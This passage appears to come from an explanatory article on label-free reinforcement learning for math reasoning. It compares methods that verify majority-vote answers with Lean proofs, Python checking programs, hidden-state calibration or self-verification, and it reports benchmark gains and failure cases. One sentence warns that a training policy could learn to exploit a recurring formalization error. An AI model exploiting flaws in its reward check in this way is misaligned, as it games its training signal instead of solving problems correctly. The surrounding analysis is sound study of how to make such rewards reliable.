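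Lean may also fail to settle the question, because a right answer can be hard to prove. In that case, the method ignores the most frequent answer and gives the other answers rewards that average to zero. If 12 wins the vote but Lean cannot verify it, training does not reinforce that answer, and rollouts with other answers still provide some signal.

With three models, *JURY-RL* did better on mathematics than other methods without labels. It matched training on true labels when the models had one attempt and beat it when they had several. The models also kept a greater variety of responses, which suggests that the method avoids some of the sharpening caused by plain voting.

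As with any formal proof, a wrong answer may become provable if the translation from ordinary language changes the problem. A translation error that recurs across problems would be especially dangerous, because the policy could learn to exploit it. Also, when Lean rarely finds a proof, most right answers earn no positive reward.

### Giving checked answers more votes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that takes fewer resources and needs no formal statement. For each rollout, a second language model writes a short Python program that recalculates the answer. If the program's output matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets extra votes, typically five instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and the reward is otherwise the same as in TTRL.

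In the group with five rollouts for 12, two for 15 and one for 9, the plain vote picks 12. If both programs for 15 confirm that answer and none of the other programs confirm theirs, 15 beats 12 by ten votes to five.

The method did better than TTRL in all 15 comparisons across five small models and three benchmarks. The biggest improvements were on the 2024 AIME, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8% and Llama-3.2-3B from 13.3% to 17.1%. On MATH-500, the gains were only one to two points. Five points on the AIME is 1.5 questions out of 30, so the consistency across models is more convincing than any single result.

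Running code accounted for only part of the gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a language model that judged the rollouts without running anything raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 18.3%, and running the programs added the remaining 2.5 points. When each policy wrote its own checking programs, so that the Python interpreter was the only outside source, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B scored almost as well as with a separate verifier, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached only 16.7%.

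### When the outside check is weak

Giving extra votes to answers that a verifier confirms can help even if the verifier is often wrong. On Llama-3.2-3B's rollouts, the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier confirmed 59.1% of the right answers, but only 39.4% of the answers it confirmed were right. Its overall accuracy was 73.3%, which implies that it confirmed about 23% of the wrong answers. If each confirmed rollout gets five votes and every other rollout gets one, a right rollout gets 3.4 votes on average and a wrong one gets 1.9. A right answer can therefore win with about 57% as many rollouts as the leading wrong answer.

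Liao and colleagues found that counting only the rollouts the verifier confirmed was less reliable than a weighted vote. If the verifier rejects every correct answer, filtering leaves only wrong ones, whereas a correct answer can still win a weighted vote if enough rollouts gave it.

A weak enough verifier made training worse than no check. When Qwen2.5-0.5B trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, its average score was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain TTRL. The verifier often copied the rollout's answer into a program that just printed it. If it did this for every rollout, each would get five votes and the result would be the same as in a plain vote. But some of its programs failed to run, so whether an answer got extra votes depended partly on chance.

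The check works best when a tool can test the whole problem. Liao and colleagues also trained a small model on logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. The verifier translated each solution into logical formulas, and a solver checked them. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while plain voting lowered it to 48.6%. A bad translation could still lead to a wrong verdict, but if the formulas are right, the verdict does not depend on which answer the policy gives most often.

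### Methods that add no outside information

Other methods are designed to extract more information from the policy's own rollouts. *SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the rollouts' hidden states. It gives more weight to groups whose rollouts differ substantially along a moderate number of directions, and less to groups that are nearly identical or scattered. Within a group, it favors rollouts that vary in the same ways as the others. On two 8-billion-parameter models, it beat the strongest earlier label-free methods by an average of 2.7 points in mathematics and 1.1 points on other reasoning tasks.

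Hidden states contain details that final answers leave out, but they still come from the policy. If most rollouts reflect the same misunderstanding, their hidden states may agree just as their answers do.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to check its own votes. After a vote, the policy judges several of the rollouts that gave the majority answer, and the problem stays in training only if the policy accepts more than half of them. It learns to judge by treating the majority answer as correct and the least frequent answer as incorrect. It also practises revising the solutions it rejects.

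Under plain voting, reward accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from nearly 95% to about 80%, and label accuracy stayed around 70%. With CoVerRL, reward accuracy stayed above 90%, and label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. Part of that rise may come from dropping hard problems, where the vote is more often wrong.

Average first-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with TTRL, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues' headline gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points include answers the policy corrected after rejecting its first attempt.

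The policy can improve without outside information because it can learn what a sound solution looks like on problems where the vote is right, then apply this to problems where the vote is wrong. The trained verifier is still weak on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B judged its solutions correctly 58.8% of the time, up from 12.9%. Rejecting every solution would have been correct about 85% of the time, since only 14.6% of its first attempts were right. Its judgments were still somewhat informative, because revising the solutions it rejected raised accuracy to 17.1%. But the policy learns to accept whatever wins the vote, so if a mistake wins on many similar problems, the policy also learns to judge that mistake as correct.
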